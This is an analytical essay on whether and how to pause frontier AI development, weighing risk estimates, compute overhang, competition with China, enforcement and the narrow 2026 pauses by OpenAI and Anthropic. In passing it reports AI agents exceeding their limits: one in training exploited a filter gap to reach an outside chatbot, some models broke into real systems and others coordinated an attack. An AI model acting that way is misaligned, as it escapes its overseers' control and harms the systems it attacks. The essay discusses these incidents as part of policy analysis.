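One reasonable argument for a pause is that it is hard to study something that keeps changing. Researchers soon got a rough version of a pause anyway. OpenAI kept updating GPT-4, but about a year passed before a rival released a model that clearly beat the original version. Nobody used that year to produce the shared, audited safety protocols that the 2023 letter's signatories wanted.

A real pause might have done better by freeing the people who were training the next models. The careers organisation 80,000 Hours estimated that about 400 people were working to reduce existential risks from AI, well above the institute's figure of 100 safety workers. Six months of work by those 400 people came to about 200 person-years, and moving 500 capabilities researchers to safety for the same period would have added another 250. The signatories did ask laboratories to shift their research towards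 safety, but a company could just as easily have spent the pause designing its next model, as the Soviet Union prepared its next nuclear tests before 1961.

Some people doubt that safety researchers could have used the time well even with more staff. Astral Codex Ten's *Pause For Thought* describes a "surgical pause", timed for just before somebody builds dangerous AI, because alignment research works better on more advanced models. LeCun similarly argued that stopping research would also stop people from learning how to make AI safer.

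The safety work since 2023 partly supports them. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) assessed whether Anthropic's models might take harmful actions of their own accord and found the risk "very low, but not fully negligible". *Summary and Comments on Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* calls this the first time a developer had made something like a safety case, a structured argument that a model is safe enough. In early 2026, for its *Frontier Risk Report*, METR examined the risk from agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI.

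Researchers would have learned little about sabotage from the March 2023 version of GPT-4, which was a poor agent. But companies could have started giving outsiders access and publishing their own evidence in 2023 without a stronger model, and they took more than two years to reach the pilot stage.

A pause today would have a clearer purpose than the one proposed in 2023. Cotra thinks developers first need a shared understanding of how great the risk of losing control is now, what companies are doing about it and how well that works. All three concern models that already exist. I would expect six months to produce real progress on what companies are doing, since they already know and would only have to publish it. I would expect much less progress on how great the risk is and how well the companies' measures work.

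### Yudkowsky's thirty years

Like Ng, Eliezer Yudkowsky thought six months would achieve almost nothing, but for the opposite reason. Ng expected human-level AI to take perhaps 50 years, so six months was 1% of the wait. In *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough*, published in TIME magazine, Yudkowsky (2023) noted that AI had taken over 60 years to reach its current abilities and thought that making superhuman AI safe could take at least half as long. Six months is less than 2% of 30 years. In the inequality above, both thought *f* was near zero, but Ng thought *r* was tiny and Yudkowsky thought it was close to 1.

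Yudkowsky's main argument is that people would get only one try. Engineers normally learn from failures, but if the first superhuman system kills everyone, nobody will be left to learn. Weaker systems do fail first, as they did in 2026, and developers learn from those failures, but this helps only if the lessons carry over to a system much more capable than its makers.

He therefore wanted an indefinite, worldwide halt to large training runs, without exceptions for governments or armies. States would shut down all large clusters, track every chip sold and keep lowering the limit on compute as methods improved. He might have exempted AI that worked only on biology and had never trained on text from the internet, but would have dropped that exception if it caused complications. If a country outside the agreement built a large cluster, he thought members should be willing to destroy it by airstrike,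 even at some risk of nuclear war.

The argument that followed was mostly about the airstrikes. One commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum thought the plan made sense for someone who puts the chance of doom above 99%, but called it "absolutely insane" for someone who puts it below 20%.

Whether the plan would save lives overall depends on how much it would reduce the risk of extinction and how much it would raise the risk of nuclear war. Suppose the chance of extinction is 20% and the halt would cut it to 10%, which would save 800 million lives on average. If a nuclear war would kill 5 billion people, the plan could raise the chance of war by up to 16 percentage points before it caused more deaths than it prevented. If secret projects meant that the halt cut the risk of extinction only to 19%, the limit would be 1.6 points. Someone can therefore take the danger very seriously and still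 reject the plan, because they doubt that it would work or expect the threats to lead to war.

Another commenter mentioned that Israel bombed an unfinished Iraqi reactor in 1981 and a suspected Syrian one in 2007, and that neither attack led to a war. But neither Iraq nor Syria had nuclear weapons, so these cases are weak evidence about what would happen if a data centre were bombed in a country that does.

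A third commenter raised a version of the unilateralist's curse, arguing that people whose estimates are far from other experts' should be slow to take drastic action. But Yudkowsky was asking governments to act, and they would also hear from the other experts.

### Why the line should fall at GPT-4

Aaronson was spending the year at OpenAI working on the theory of AI safety, though he wrote only for himself. He didn't find the idea of a pause absurd, and thought that one major human tragedy caused by generative AI might be enough to win him over. But he had four questions for the signatories:

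1. Would the same reasoning have stopped the printing press, radio or the internet?
2. Why six months, and not six weeks or six years?
3. How would anyone know when it was safe to resume?
4. Had they been mocking GPT as unimpressive until the week before?

Aaronson thought Yudkowsky could answer all of them, since Yudkowsky believed that AI might become to people what people are to orangutans. Aaronson was more puzzled by signatories who considered GPT-4 both stupid and dangerous. If GPT-4 was dangerous because it was stupid, a smarter GPT-5 ought to be safer.

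The 2026 incidents suggest that a model can be skilled and still have poor judgment. The Claude models broke into real systems despite evidence that the systems were real. More skill without better judgment makes this problem worse.

Aaronson's questions about timing lead to the question of why the line should fall at GPT-4, though he didn't ask it directly. Margaret Mitchell, who wrote the statement with Gebru and Bender, complained in Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research* that it was unclear what counted as more powerful than GPT-4. Even a clear line would have needed a justification. The usual one is that nobody knew where the danger began, so it was safest to stop at the strongest model that people had already used without disaster. That reasoning applies equally well at any level, including GPT-3 in 2020 and GPT-6 today.

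With hindsight, GPT-4 was too low a line for a pause, at least for catastrophic risk. Aaronson saw too many gaps in the argument that a GPT-5 training run could kill everyone, and OpenAI has since trained GPT-5 without a catastrophe. As late as July 2026, METR considered the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models low. If laboratories had stopped at GPT-4 until they could prove larger models safe, they might have given up more than three years of models that were far from catastrophically dangerous. A six-month pause would have sacrificed much less progress, but it would have come more than two years before the risks it was mainly meant to address.

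A surgical pause avoids this waste only if someone can tell when the dangerous moment has arrived. On November 5, METR published its view that Anthropic's models from July, sixteen weeks earlier, might have crossed a warning threshold. If AI is advancing quickly, a pause that waits for such a finding could easily start too late. So it seems better to stop somewhat early and accept that people will later call the precaution unnecessary.

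### How the 2023 predictions have done

| Who | Prediction in 2023 | In December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| LeCun | rivals will soon match OpenAI's models | borne out: Claude 3 Opus beat GPT-4 on many tests within a year |
| Narayanan and Kapoor | language models will be too cheap and widespread to contain | borne out at GPT-4's level: the open model gpt-oss-120B reasons much better |
| Yudkowsky | six months will not be enough to make superhuman AI safe | borne out: more than three years haven't been enough |
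| Narayanan and Kapoor | larger models matter less than connecting models to tools and apps | mixed: post-training drove most progress until 2026, then pretraining sped up |
| LeCun | scaling up language models won't be enough for human-level AI | unresolved: training in reasoning has added a great deal |
| LeCun | it is too early to work on the safety of human-level AI | failed: companies already need methods they don't have |
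| Ng | there is no realistic risk of AI escape | failed for test environments, untested for human control as a whole |
| Future of Life Institute | laboratories would use a pause to agree on safer methods | untested: they didn't pause |
| Yudkowsky | superhuman AI built with anything like current methods will kill everyone | untested |

LeCun and Ng were wrong mostly about how fast AI would advance. LeCun said in 2023 that language models "can't really plan", and three years later hundreds of them were coordinating an attack. That is a good reason to give less weight to confident claims that some ability is decades away. It is only weak evidence for Yudkowsky's view that AI will kill everyone, since AI could advance quickly without doing so.

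The two untested predictions at the bottom of the table matter most for a moratorium, but only the institute's can be tested safely. Ng's belief that governments could quickly shut down a harmful AI system can also be tested. As a drill, a government could order a company to find and stop every running copy of one model, and time how long it takes.

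## Whether a pause would backfire: competitors, stored-up progress and lost benefits

Someone can believe advanced AI is dangerous and still oppose a pause, expecting the attempt to make things worse. In September 2023 the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site where many people worry about AI, held a week-long debate on pausing AI. In *AI pause will likely backfire*, the AI researcher Nora Belrose (2023) asked readers to judge the pause governments would probably adopt, rather than an ideal one. She thought it would cover only some countries and leave chip research alone, so computing power would build up until governments lifted the pause in a hurry. She also opposed a global pause because she thought the institutions needed to enforce it could lead to permanent tyranny.

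### If the careful stop and China continues

One objection to a pause is that if American companies stop training stronger models and Chinese companies don't, the Chinese companies will overtake them. The first really dangerous system would then come from developers who worried less about the danger, or an authoritarian government would use it to gain a lasting military advantage. *The problems with a moratorium on training large AI systems*, published by the Brookings Institution, a research institute in Washington, raised a version of this objection soon after the 2023 letter. It warned that a US moratorium would have no force abroad and would leave the country behind in AI.

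How quickly that would happen depends on the size of the American lead, and estimates of it seem to conflict. According to Epoch AI, Chinese models trailed by an average of seven months between 2023 and the end of 2025, with a range of 4 to 14 months. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) tested the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026 and put it about eight months behind. In November, *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) put the gap at up to nine months. But Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) found that the gap "has closed almost completely". Bloomberg Intelligence put it at 6% in June, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026), and the state-owned China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) put it at about 3% in October.

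Much of the conflict probably comes from the choice of tests. On a well-known set of science questions, DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 90% and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 96%. On a programming test that CAISI built and kept private, they scored 44% and 78%. Public tests can understate a gap because scores bunch together near the top and developers can prepare for the questions. On the tests DeepSeek chose to report, its model looked only about two months behind. A joint British and American study, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), found that the newest model from the Chinese company Moonshot was significantly worse at hacking than the latest frontier models. A lead of six to nine months is therefore a better working figure than 3%.

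American companies also have more chips, but this has protected their lead less than one might expect. xAI's Grok 4, released in July 2025, took an estimated 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP to train. Kimi K2 Thinking, released four months later by the Chinese company Moonshot, took about 4.2 × 10²⁴, less than 1% as much. Grok 4 scored 147 on Epoch AI's capability index, and Kimi K2 Thinking scored 145. The compute estimate for Grok 4 is speculative, but the difference would still be big even if the estimate were far off.

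Part of the explanation may be distillation, training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. Ahmed lists export controls on chips and a crackdown on distillation among the pressures on Chinese laboratories. If Chinese developers rely heavily on American models, their progress would slow when those models stopped improving. That is why a follower in Gan's model takes a year to close a six-month gap.

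The number of competitors behind the leaders also matters. Gul (2026), in *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*, counts three leading American developers and a changing group of dozens in China. American companies could hardly persuade all the Chinese developers to join a voluntary pause, although the Chinese government could order them to stop. Anyone in any country can also download open-weight models and build on them. Epoch AI found that the best of these had trailed the best closed models by an average of only four months since January 2026.

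With a seven-month lead, American developers could stop for three months and still be ahead, which Carlsmith calls "burning a lead". A six-month pause would use up nearly all of that lead, and a pause of several years would probably let someone else overtake them. The objection that competitors would catch up is therefore very strong against a long pause by one country.

It is much weaker if the rival stops too. In an example of Carlsmith's, a country that builds superintelligence first faces a 50% chance of human extinction. If its rival builds it first, the chance is 60%, and if neither rushes, it is 10%. Let a future led by one's own country be worth 1 and a future led by the rival be worth *v*, with a shared future halfway between and extinction worth nothing. If the rival rushes, rushing as well and arriving first brings 0.5, while holding back brings only 0.4*v*. If the rival holds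 back, rushing still brings 0.5, but holding back brings

0.9 × (1 + *v*)/2

which is greater than 0.5 whenever *v* is above one ninth. So a government could strongly dislike the idea of a world led by its rival and still do better by stopping, provided the rival stops.

The result depends on the risks. If rushing carried a 5% chance of extinction and holding back carried 1%, *v* would have to exceed 0.92, so only a government that hardly cared who led would stop.

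Secret projects could also undermine a joint pause. Carlsmith uses an estimate that the compute needed for a given level of performance halves every eight months. At that rate, a project with a tenth of a paused leader's compute could catch up in a little over two years, and one with a hundredth in about four and a half. Research would probably be slower during a pause, unless AI systems did much of it. Carlsmith concludes that a large coalition could be fairly confident of maintaining an effective pause for a few years, but perhaps not for decades.

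Continuing to race also carries risks. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) suggest that the United States could make itself safer by showing restraint. They argue that if America's adversaries see its AI programme as a severe enough threat, they may take extreme preventive action, even if the technology could never deliver the dominance they fear. A country that wins the race may therefore be attacked before it can use its advantage, which makes the lead somewhat less valuable than the competitor objection assumes.

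### Compute overhang

During a pause, engineers keep improving chips and researchers keep improving methods, but nobody may use them to train a stronger model. This built-up computing power and knowledge of better methods, called a compute overhang, means that developers can make a large jump when the pause ends. Belrose considered overhang especially dangerous because developers learn to control AI by building a system, seeing what goes wrong and correcting it in the next one, and a large jump skips the systems in between.

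Her estimate covered only chips. The computing power a dollar buys had doubled every 2.5 years, or by a factor of 16 in ten years but only 1.3 in one. Over a short pause, better methods and higher spending matter more. Suppose governments ban all frontier training for a year, during which methods improve threefold. When the ban ends, the same budget achieves about four times as much (1.3 × 3). If companies also keep expanding their data centres, so that the largest possible run grows 4.3-fold, its average annual rate since 2010, that run achieves about 13 times as much (4.3 × 3).

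Governments could release this progress all at once or raise the limit every three months. The table shows the effective compute of the largest permitted run relative to the level at the start of the pause, assuming underlying progress continues at 13-fold a year.

| Months since the pause began | Sudden release | Steps of 3.6× | Steps of 1.9× |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 13 | 1 | 1 |
| 15 | 24 | 3.6 | 1.9 |
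| 18 | 46 | 13 | 3.6 |
| 21 | 88 | 46 | 6.8 |
| 24 | 166 | 166 | 13 |

Releasing stored-up progress all at once after a one-year pause puts developers where they would have been without the pause, but in a single 13-fold step. With quarterly steps of 3.6×, catching up takes another year. Quarterly steps of 1.9× match the ordinary pace, so AI stays a year behind permanently and developers have as long to study each new level as they would have had without a pause.

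Belrose objected that even a gradual release would let the hardware available for training improve faster than it would have naturally. This is true of the 3.6× steps but not of the 1.9× steps. Under the slower schedule, however, the overhang never goes away, so a developer who broke the rules could jump 13-fold at any time, and inspectors would have to stay vigilant indefinitely.

She also doubted that governments would manage a careful release. Countries outside the pause would be catching up, and the pressure to lift it all at once would grow as they got closer. Brookings expected a six-month moratorium to cause problems even without foreign rivals, because some people would want to extend it and others to lift or rewrite it, and companies couldn't plan hiring or research in the meantime. Writing the schedule into the original agreement would help with both problems, though a government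 that felt it was losing a race could still abandon the schedule.

The size of the overhang depends on the form of the rule. If governments limit the computation in each training run instead of stopping frontier training, developers can use better methods as they find them, and only the 4.3-fold growth in computing power builds up. Even less builds up if investors see no point in larger data centres that nobody may use for larger runs. But the better methods also make AI more capable during the pause, so a limit slows progress less than a full stop would.

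OpenAI may have accidentally produced a small overhang in 2026, if it applied two years of saved-up pretraining research at once. No catastrophe followed, but a jump matters most if it skips the levels of AI ability at which careful work would have helped most. felipecalerof therefore argues in *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary?* that slowdowns should move AI gradually through these "critical windows", for instance with taxes that officials can adjust as evidence comes in.

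One commenter on Belrose's essay proposed a limit that would never need an end date, starting at about 10²⁶ FLOP in 2023 and doubling every year. If it had risen smoothly from that September, it would have been about 2.7 × 10²⁶ when xAI released Grok 3 in February 2025, at an estimated 3.5 × 10²⁶. By September 2026 it would have reached 8 × 10²⁶, slightly below GPT-6 Astra. The limit would therefore have affected xAI in 2025 and OpenAI by 2026, but not most other developers. This would have been more of a slowdown than a moratorium, and would have created little overhang but also gained little time.

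Belrose also wanted steady progress because a pause would restrict safety researchers to models no stronger than GPT-4, which she thought developers could already align pretty well. Before GPT-3 appeared in 2020, researchers had nothing like a general AI to experiment on, and she considered most of their theoretical work useless or misleading. Other commenters replied that GPT-4 alone could supply hundreds of doctoral theses, and that safety research wouldn't fall behind during a pause if capabilities had stopped as well. Researchers in 2023 did have plenty left to study, but Belrose's point gets stronger the longer a pause lasts, because the remaining questions increasingly concern abilities that the permitted models don't have.

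### What a year of delay costs

A moratorium would also delay the benefits of the next models. Brookings mentions drug development, medical diagnosis, education and access to legal services, and expects other benefits that nobody can foresee. People could keep using existing models, so they would miss only what stronger ones would add, but that loss could be very large if stronger models led to cures for major diseases.

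The inequality that weighs risk against cost also works one year at a time. Let *B* be the benefit lost in a year of delay, *D* the amount by which that year lowers the probability of catastrophe, and *V* the value that a catastrophe would destroy. The smallest reduction that justifies another year, the break-even reduction, is

*D* = *B*/*V*

Carlsmith tries this with assumptions that favour speed. About 60 million of the world's 8 billion people die each year, and he assumes safe superintelligence would prevent all those deaths. If only people alive today count, *B* is 60 million lives, *V* is 8 billion and the break-even reduction is 0.75 percentage points a year.

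If future people count, *V* grows, which makes waiting look better. But delay also exposes those future people to other disasters, such as nuclear war or an engineered pandemic. Carlsmith assumes a 0.1% chance each year that one of these ruins humanity's future, and that safe superintelligence would remove this risk too. With *V* in billions of lives, *B* is then 0.06 + 0.001*V*, and the break-even reduction is

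*D* = 0.001 + 0.06/*V*

| Weight given to future people | *V* (billion lives) | Break-even reduction per year |
|---|---|---|
| none | 8 | 0.85 points |
| as much as everyone alive today | 16 | 0.48 points |
| 9 times as much | 80 | 0.18 points |
| 99 times as much | 800 | 0.11 points |
| unlimited | no limit | 0.10 points |

If future people count, the reduction in AI risk needed to justify a pause is up to eight or nine times smaller. It never falls to zero, even if the future holds trillions of people, because a longer wait exposes all of them to other risks.

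The length of the best pause depends on how fast safety improves. Suppose the first year lowers the risk of catastrophe by 2 percentage points and each later year achieves half as much as the one before. Someone who counts only living people should stop after two years, because the third would lower the risk by 0.5 points and they need 0.85 to justify another year. Someone who gives future people unlimited weight should continue for five years. In Bostrom's models, which count only people alive today, the best pause also lasts a few years at most, even when the initial risk is as high as 99%.

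Bostrom assumed a death rate of 2.5% a year, because the average person has about 40 years left. Carlsmith thinks that is much too high and uses 0.75%. For a short pause, Carlsmith's figure is better because it reflects the deaths that would happen during the pause. Over several decades, more of today's population would reach old age and the rate would rise towards Bostrom's.

Lost income adds relatively little. If a year's delay cost the world $6 trillion and people would pay $2 million to save a life, the loss would equal 3 million lives, or about 0.04 points. Income matters more to someone who expects AI to make people richer without making them live much longer. For that person, *B* no longer includes the deaths, and the break-even reduction falls to a small fraction of a point.

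Carlsmith thinks a pause could easily beat the break-even figure for several years, though perhaps not for decades. That is plausible if the initial estimate of the risk is fairly high. A reduction of 0.85 percentage points in a year would remove about 4% of a 20% risk, but 85% of a 1% risk, which is very hard to believe. Nobody has measured how much risk a year of safety research removes, so people who agree on every other number here can still reach opposite conclusions.

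The 0.1% could also change during the pause. Existing AI might help people make biological weapons before defences improve, which would make waiting more dangerous, or it might help improve the defences. If superintelligence would prevent only some deaths, or take decades to do so, delay would do less harm than the table suggests. Some people would end a moratorium only after a formal proof of safety or a near-perfect consensus. Carlsmith's practical lesson for them is that, past some point, extra certainty is not worth the harm done by waiting for it.

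### Enforcement, power and secrecy

Whoever enforced a global pause would need to inspect data centres everywhere and be able to stop a government that refused to comply. Belrose feared that this would require something close to a world government, which might become a permanent tyranny.

Carlsmith shares some of this worry but thinks it depends on how governments organise the pause. Within one country, the regulator doesn't need to own the technology. The US Federal Aviation Administration, for example, certifies aircraft without building any, and airlines can still choose among several manufacturers. Rival states have no neutral regulator above them, so they might merge their AI work into one project, or one country might use its military superiority to impose the rules on the rest. In both cases, the people who decide what is safe would also control the most powerful AI.

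The power needed to enforce a pause also depends on what the rule covers. Counting chips is fairly unobtrusive, but checking that nobody anywhere is inventing a better algorithm would take surveillance that Carlsmith finds much scarier. An agreement meant to last for decades would need more of this surveillance.

This danger can be included in the same calculation as the lost benefits. If enforcement adds 0.2 percentage points a year to the chance of permanent tyranny, and that tyranny would be half as bad as extinction, the break-even reduction rises by 0.1 points. It doubles from 0.1 to 0.2 points for someone who gives future people unlimited weight, but rises only from 0.85 to 0.95 for someone who counts only living people. The objection is therefore most serious for people who care most about the distant future, who often favour a pause.

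A race can concentrate power too, since a company or government that reached superintelligence well before everyone else might not need anyone's consent afterwards. A fair comparison therefore weighs the risk of tyranny from enforcement against the risk from the race, and Carlsmith leaves open which is more likely to lead to tyranny. Governments could lower the risk from enforcement by dividing oversight among independent bodies, publishing what inspectors do and giving the agreement an end date. That last measure, however, would bring back the weakness that ended the WTO's moratorium.

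A ban might also drive research out of sight. Belrose predicted that illegal laboratories would train models remotely on computers in countries without a pause, and that the researchers who cared least about safety would join companies there. Brookings argued that violations would be nearly impossible to detect without a whistleblower, because data and computing power are easy to get and have many legal uses.

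That was too pessimistic about the largest training runs but is much more accurate for small runs and research on methods. The commenter who suggested the doubling limit argued that a ceiling of 10²³ FLOP would be easy to evade and would let other countries get ahead, while a ceiling of 10²⁸ would have neither problem. A high ceiling keeps most research in the open, but it protects against dangerous AI only if building it takes more computation than the ceiling allows.

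Carlsmith is more hopeful about enforcement within one country, where governments already outlaw research on chemical and biological weapons, though the incentives to break a ban on AI research would be stronger.

Belrose expected a pause to become harder to enforce each year as training hardware became cheaper and smaller, and counted this against a pause. Barnett treats the same trend as a reason to act early. Both can be right, because a pause that depends on chips being rare and expensive can work only for a limited time. Governments would get more from it by starting before the chips spread and planning what to do once they have spread.

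### Pausing alone or together

Bringing in more countries answers some of these objections and makes others worse.

| Objection | One country pauses | All countries with many advanced chips pause |
|---|---|---|
| Competitors catch up | decisive once the pause outlasts the lead | limited mainly to secret projects |
| Overhang | foreign rivals make a sudden release more likely | remains, but members can agree on steps |
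| Lost benefits | smaller, since others keep developing AI | full cost |
| Concentrated power | modest, if the regulator builds no AI | serious |
| Research escapes control | it can move abroad or go underground | it can mainly go underground |

Brookings was criticising a moratorium by the US government alone, so its geopolitical objection doesn't apply to a treaty that includes China. Its objection about delayed benefits applies to both. Belrose's predictions about foreign laboratories and a rushed ending likewise depend on important countries staying out. Of her objections, only the fear of tyranny and the loss of feedback for safety research count strongly against a pause that everyone joins.

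David Manheim, who argued for a moratorium in the same debate, largely agreed with her about unilateral pauses. He thought that a halt by a single company or country would give an advantage to the least responsible developers, and that nobody could yet monitor an immediate pause. He wanted governments to negotiate an agreement that restricted only systems more dangerous than existing ones. Experts would relax the rules for each type of system as evidence of its safety built up. In the meantime, each country would pass a law that, from 2025, banned models larger than GPT-4 unless an international body had reviewed them.

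The deadline was meant to force governments to create that body. But if only one country had passed such a law, it would have had to pause alone in 2025, with all the disadvantages Manheim wanted to avoid. A safer version would take effect only once other countries with large numbers of advanced chips had passed the same law. Each government could then commit early without falling behind, although one refusal might keep the law from ever taking effect.

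## Pauses by AI companies: conditional promises, coordination and competition law

A company can also stop without waiting for a law, a treaty or its rivals. No leading company agreed to the pause proposed in the 2023 letter, but several soon promised to stop if tests showed a danger their safeguards couldn't handle. In September 2023 Anthropic committed to pausing whenever its models' abilities outran its safety measures, and OpenAI published a similar policy that December. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies promised not to develop or deploy a model if they couldn't keep its risks below limits they would set themselves.

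Companies accepted these conditional promises much more readily than a pause, because the promises cost them little until a model failed a test.

### Stopping together when one model fails

One company's promise does nothing about its rivals. Alaga and Schuett, in *Coordinated pausing*, proposed in September 2023 that a failed test at one company should stop work at the others too. Their scheme has five steps:

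1. Developers or outside testers check each frontier model for dangerous capabilities, such as finding security flaws or designing biological weapons.
2. If a model fails, its developer stops training it and stops developing or deploying similar models. The developer also restricts access to similar models already in use and holds back related research papers.
3. The other developers learn of the failure from the developer, a public notice or a shared auditor. They then do the same with their own similar models.
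4. The developer isolates the model, protects it against theft, works out why it failed and tries to make it safer.
5. Work resumes only when developers reach agreed safety thresholds.

The third step removes a developer's incentive not to look very hard for dangers. A developer that finds a danger and stops alone gives its rivals a lead, but if everyone stops, it can report the danger without falling behind.

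The drawback is more false alarms. Suppose five developers each test a safe model, and the tests wrongly fail safe models 5% of the time. The chance of at least one false alarm is then about 23%, and a single false alarm could stop all five developers.

Alaga and Schuett wanted the threshold for failure to be high, because a pause is disruptive, but low enough to catch every dangerous model. They did not specify the threshold or define when two models are "similar", so a rival that wanted to continue could argue that its own model was different. In a survey they cite, 93% of 51 experts agreed that laboratories should pause if they detected "sufficiently dangerous" capabilities, but that agreement means little until somebody defines "sufficiently".

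They were also unsure whether developers should stop related research or only stop publishing it.

### "Pauses done right", or permission to continue

Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, called conditional policies "pauses done right" in October 2023. He argued that such policies state what would end a pause, which campaigners for an immediate pause had trouble explaining. He added that companies were more likely to accept conditional policies and that governments could later turn them into law.

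People who wanted an immediate stop replied that these policies made continued scaling look safe. A company could keep building stronger models by default, and it chose the tests, graded them and decided which safeguards were good enough. If nobody had a test for some danger, that danger couldn't trigger a pause.

The promises have also become weaker. In April 2025 OpenAI reserved the right to relax its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its commitment to stop alone whenever its safeguards fell behind, arguing that the world could become less safe if careful developers stopped and others continued. That argument is reasonable, but it applied equally in 2023. Promises that lapse when rivals misbehave give little protection during a race, when people would need it most.

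OpenAI's policy had some effect in 2026. In August the company said it "cannot rule out" that its next model, Astra, had critical hacking abilities, and it paused some work on the model, as Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI slows Astra over critical cyber risk*. On September 1, in *Path to Astra*, OpenAI concluded that Astra had reached the "Critical" level. With the right tools and access, the model could find unknown security flaws and exploit them across many well-protected systems without step-by-step guidance.

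OpenAI added safeguards and released Astra anyway. By September 11, five weeks after the first warning, customers were using it so heavily that OpenAI had stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 plan, according to *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026). So the policy slowed the company down and probably made the release safer. But the critics had a point, because the company that would earn money from Astra also decided when it was safe enough to sell.

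Later that month, however, OpenAI held back the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, because it "didn't quite meet the bar". Beaumont (2026) reported in *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* that OpenAI had to weigh the model's greater persistence in completing tasks against unauthorised behaviour.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic stopped in 2026

On August 18 OpenAI announced a two-week pause of some of its reinforcement learning. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, it cited the attack on Hugging Face and the early evidence about Astra. The company wanted to secure its research systems, monitor more of its models' written reasoning and do more alignment research. Heath (2026) reported in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* that the company was moving resources to safety. Work on releasing Astra continued.

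The September halt went further. On September 20 an agent in training exploited a gap in its network filters and reached a public chatbot outside OpenAI. An automatic monitor raised the alarm within 15 minutes and human reviewers received it three minutes later, according to 北京商报's *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026). OpenAI stopped training its latest models, evaluating them and running them with tools. ChatGPT and the service for outside programmers stayed online.

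OpenAI announced this halt on September 25 and promised to resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards" (Condon, 2026, *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*). It resumed training on October 1, after eleven days, but abandoned the affected run and planned a new one with more alignment work, because the model had escaped even though its training already penalised such behaviour. OpenAI later reported that its frontier training no longer had live internet access and that a central system could stop a job's output within 35 seconds of an order.

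These safeguards are useful, but the condition for resuming was OpenAI's own confidence, which outsiders couldn't check. Outsiders also can't easily count the pauses. Condon called the September halt the second in three months and dated the first to July. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that Altman also said in July that the Hugging Face attack had forced OpenAI to pause training. It is unclear whether the July and August pauses were the same one.

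Anthropic made smaller changes after its own security incidents that summer. According to the Chinese report, it moved about 150 product engineers to security and reliability, froze some of its reinforcement learning environments and paused non-essential training. Then on November 30 Amodei announced that the company had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. He wanted time to improve the model's alignment and the protection of its weights. No incident had prompted the delay, according to the passage reproduced in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026). *Anthropic Delays Its Next AI Model by Six Weeks* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Anthropic will extend the delay if progress on safety and security is unsatisfactory by January.

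| | OpenAI, August | OpenAI, September 20 to October 1 | Anthropic, November to January |
|---|---|---|---|
| What stopped | some reinforcement learning | training, evaluation and tool use of the latest models | pretraining of the next model |
| What continued | other work, including Astra's release | ChatGPT and services for programmers | smaller-scale research and existing products |
| Who decided, including on exceptions | OpenAI | OpenAI | Anthropic |
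| What ends it | two weeks passing | OpenAI's confidence in new safeguards | Anthropic's satisfaction with security and alignment, in January at the earliest |

These pauses were narrow when judged by the four questions that define a moratorium. Each applied to only one company, which could make any exception it liked and decide when to resume. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, called such changes of pace a good first step but told Fortune (2026) that the industry needed "predictable, verifiable pacing" instead of ad hoc decisions. He also thought companies were still not using the time to introduce serious preventive controls.

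### Why six weeks may become three days

Amodei called a six-week delay "very substantial" because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. But Lifland (2026) reports in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* that in the AI Futures Project's model, the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, though Lifland thinks the model slightly underestimates the effect.

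The estimate assumes that Anthropic's other research continues. Its researchers can keep improving their methods in November and December, so a run that starts in January should produce a better model than one started in November. This recovers most of the lost time. A six-week halt to all capabilities research would cause a much longer delay.

Amodei and the AI Futures Project are measuring different things. Anthropic can lose customers by releasing a product late, even if the delay barely changes when dangerous AI arrives. The delay could still be worthwhile if the company uses it to make its model weights harder to steal, a benefit that the estimate of two to three days doesn't include.

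Anthropic will also try waiting 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it for research on making future models more capable. Amodei wants a law that would initially require a wait of 60 to 90 days. The aim is to slow recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build better AI systems, which then do the same.

A waiting period gains less time than its length because researchers keep working with the old model. If each new model makes research 1.5 times as fast as the previous one did, researchers using the old model during a 14-day wait complete work that would have taken 9.3 days with the new one. They lose 4.7 days per generation, or 28 days over six generations. With a 60-day wait, they lose 20 days per generation, or 120 days over six.

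The published forecasts are similar. Lifland's team expects that a 14-day wait after every model would delay AI that matches the best AI researchers by about two weeks, and AI that can do nearly all white-collar work by about four weeks. For a wait of 60 to 90 days, the team expects delays of about two months and 3.5 to 5 months, respectively. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) estimates that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days. Both forecasts use the AI Futures Project's model, so their agreement is weak evidence that either is right.

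In September Amodei had hoped that slowing down might gain "an extra year or two". On these forecasts, a 14-day wait gains about a month. The mathematician Olle Häggström compared AI development to driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon at 90 km/h. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026), he wrote that Amodei was offering to slow to about 85 km/h when he needed to stop the car. Lifland was less critical. He thought even a short wait gave Anthropic useful practice, though he wanted a longer one.

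### From a statement to a call for a slowdown

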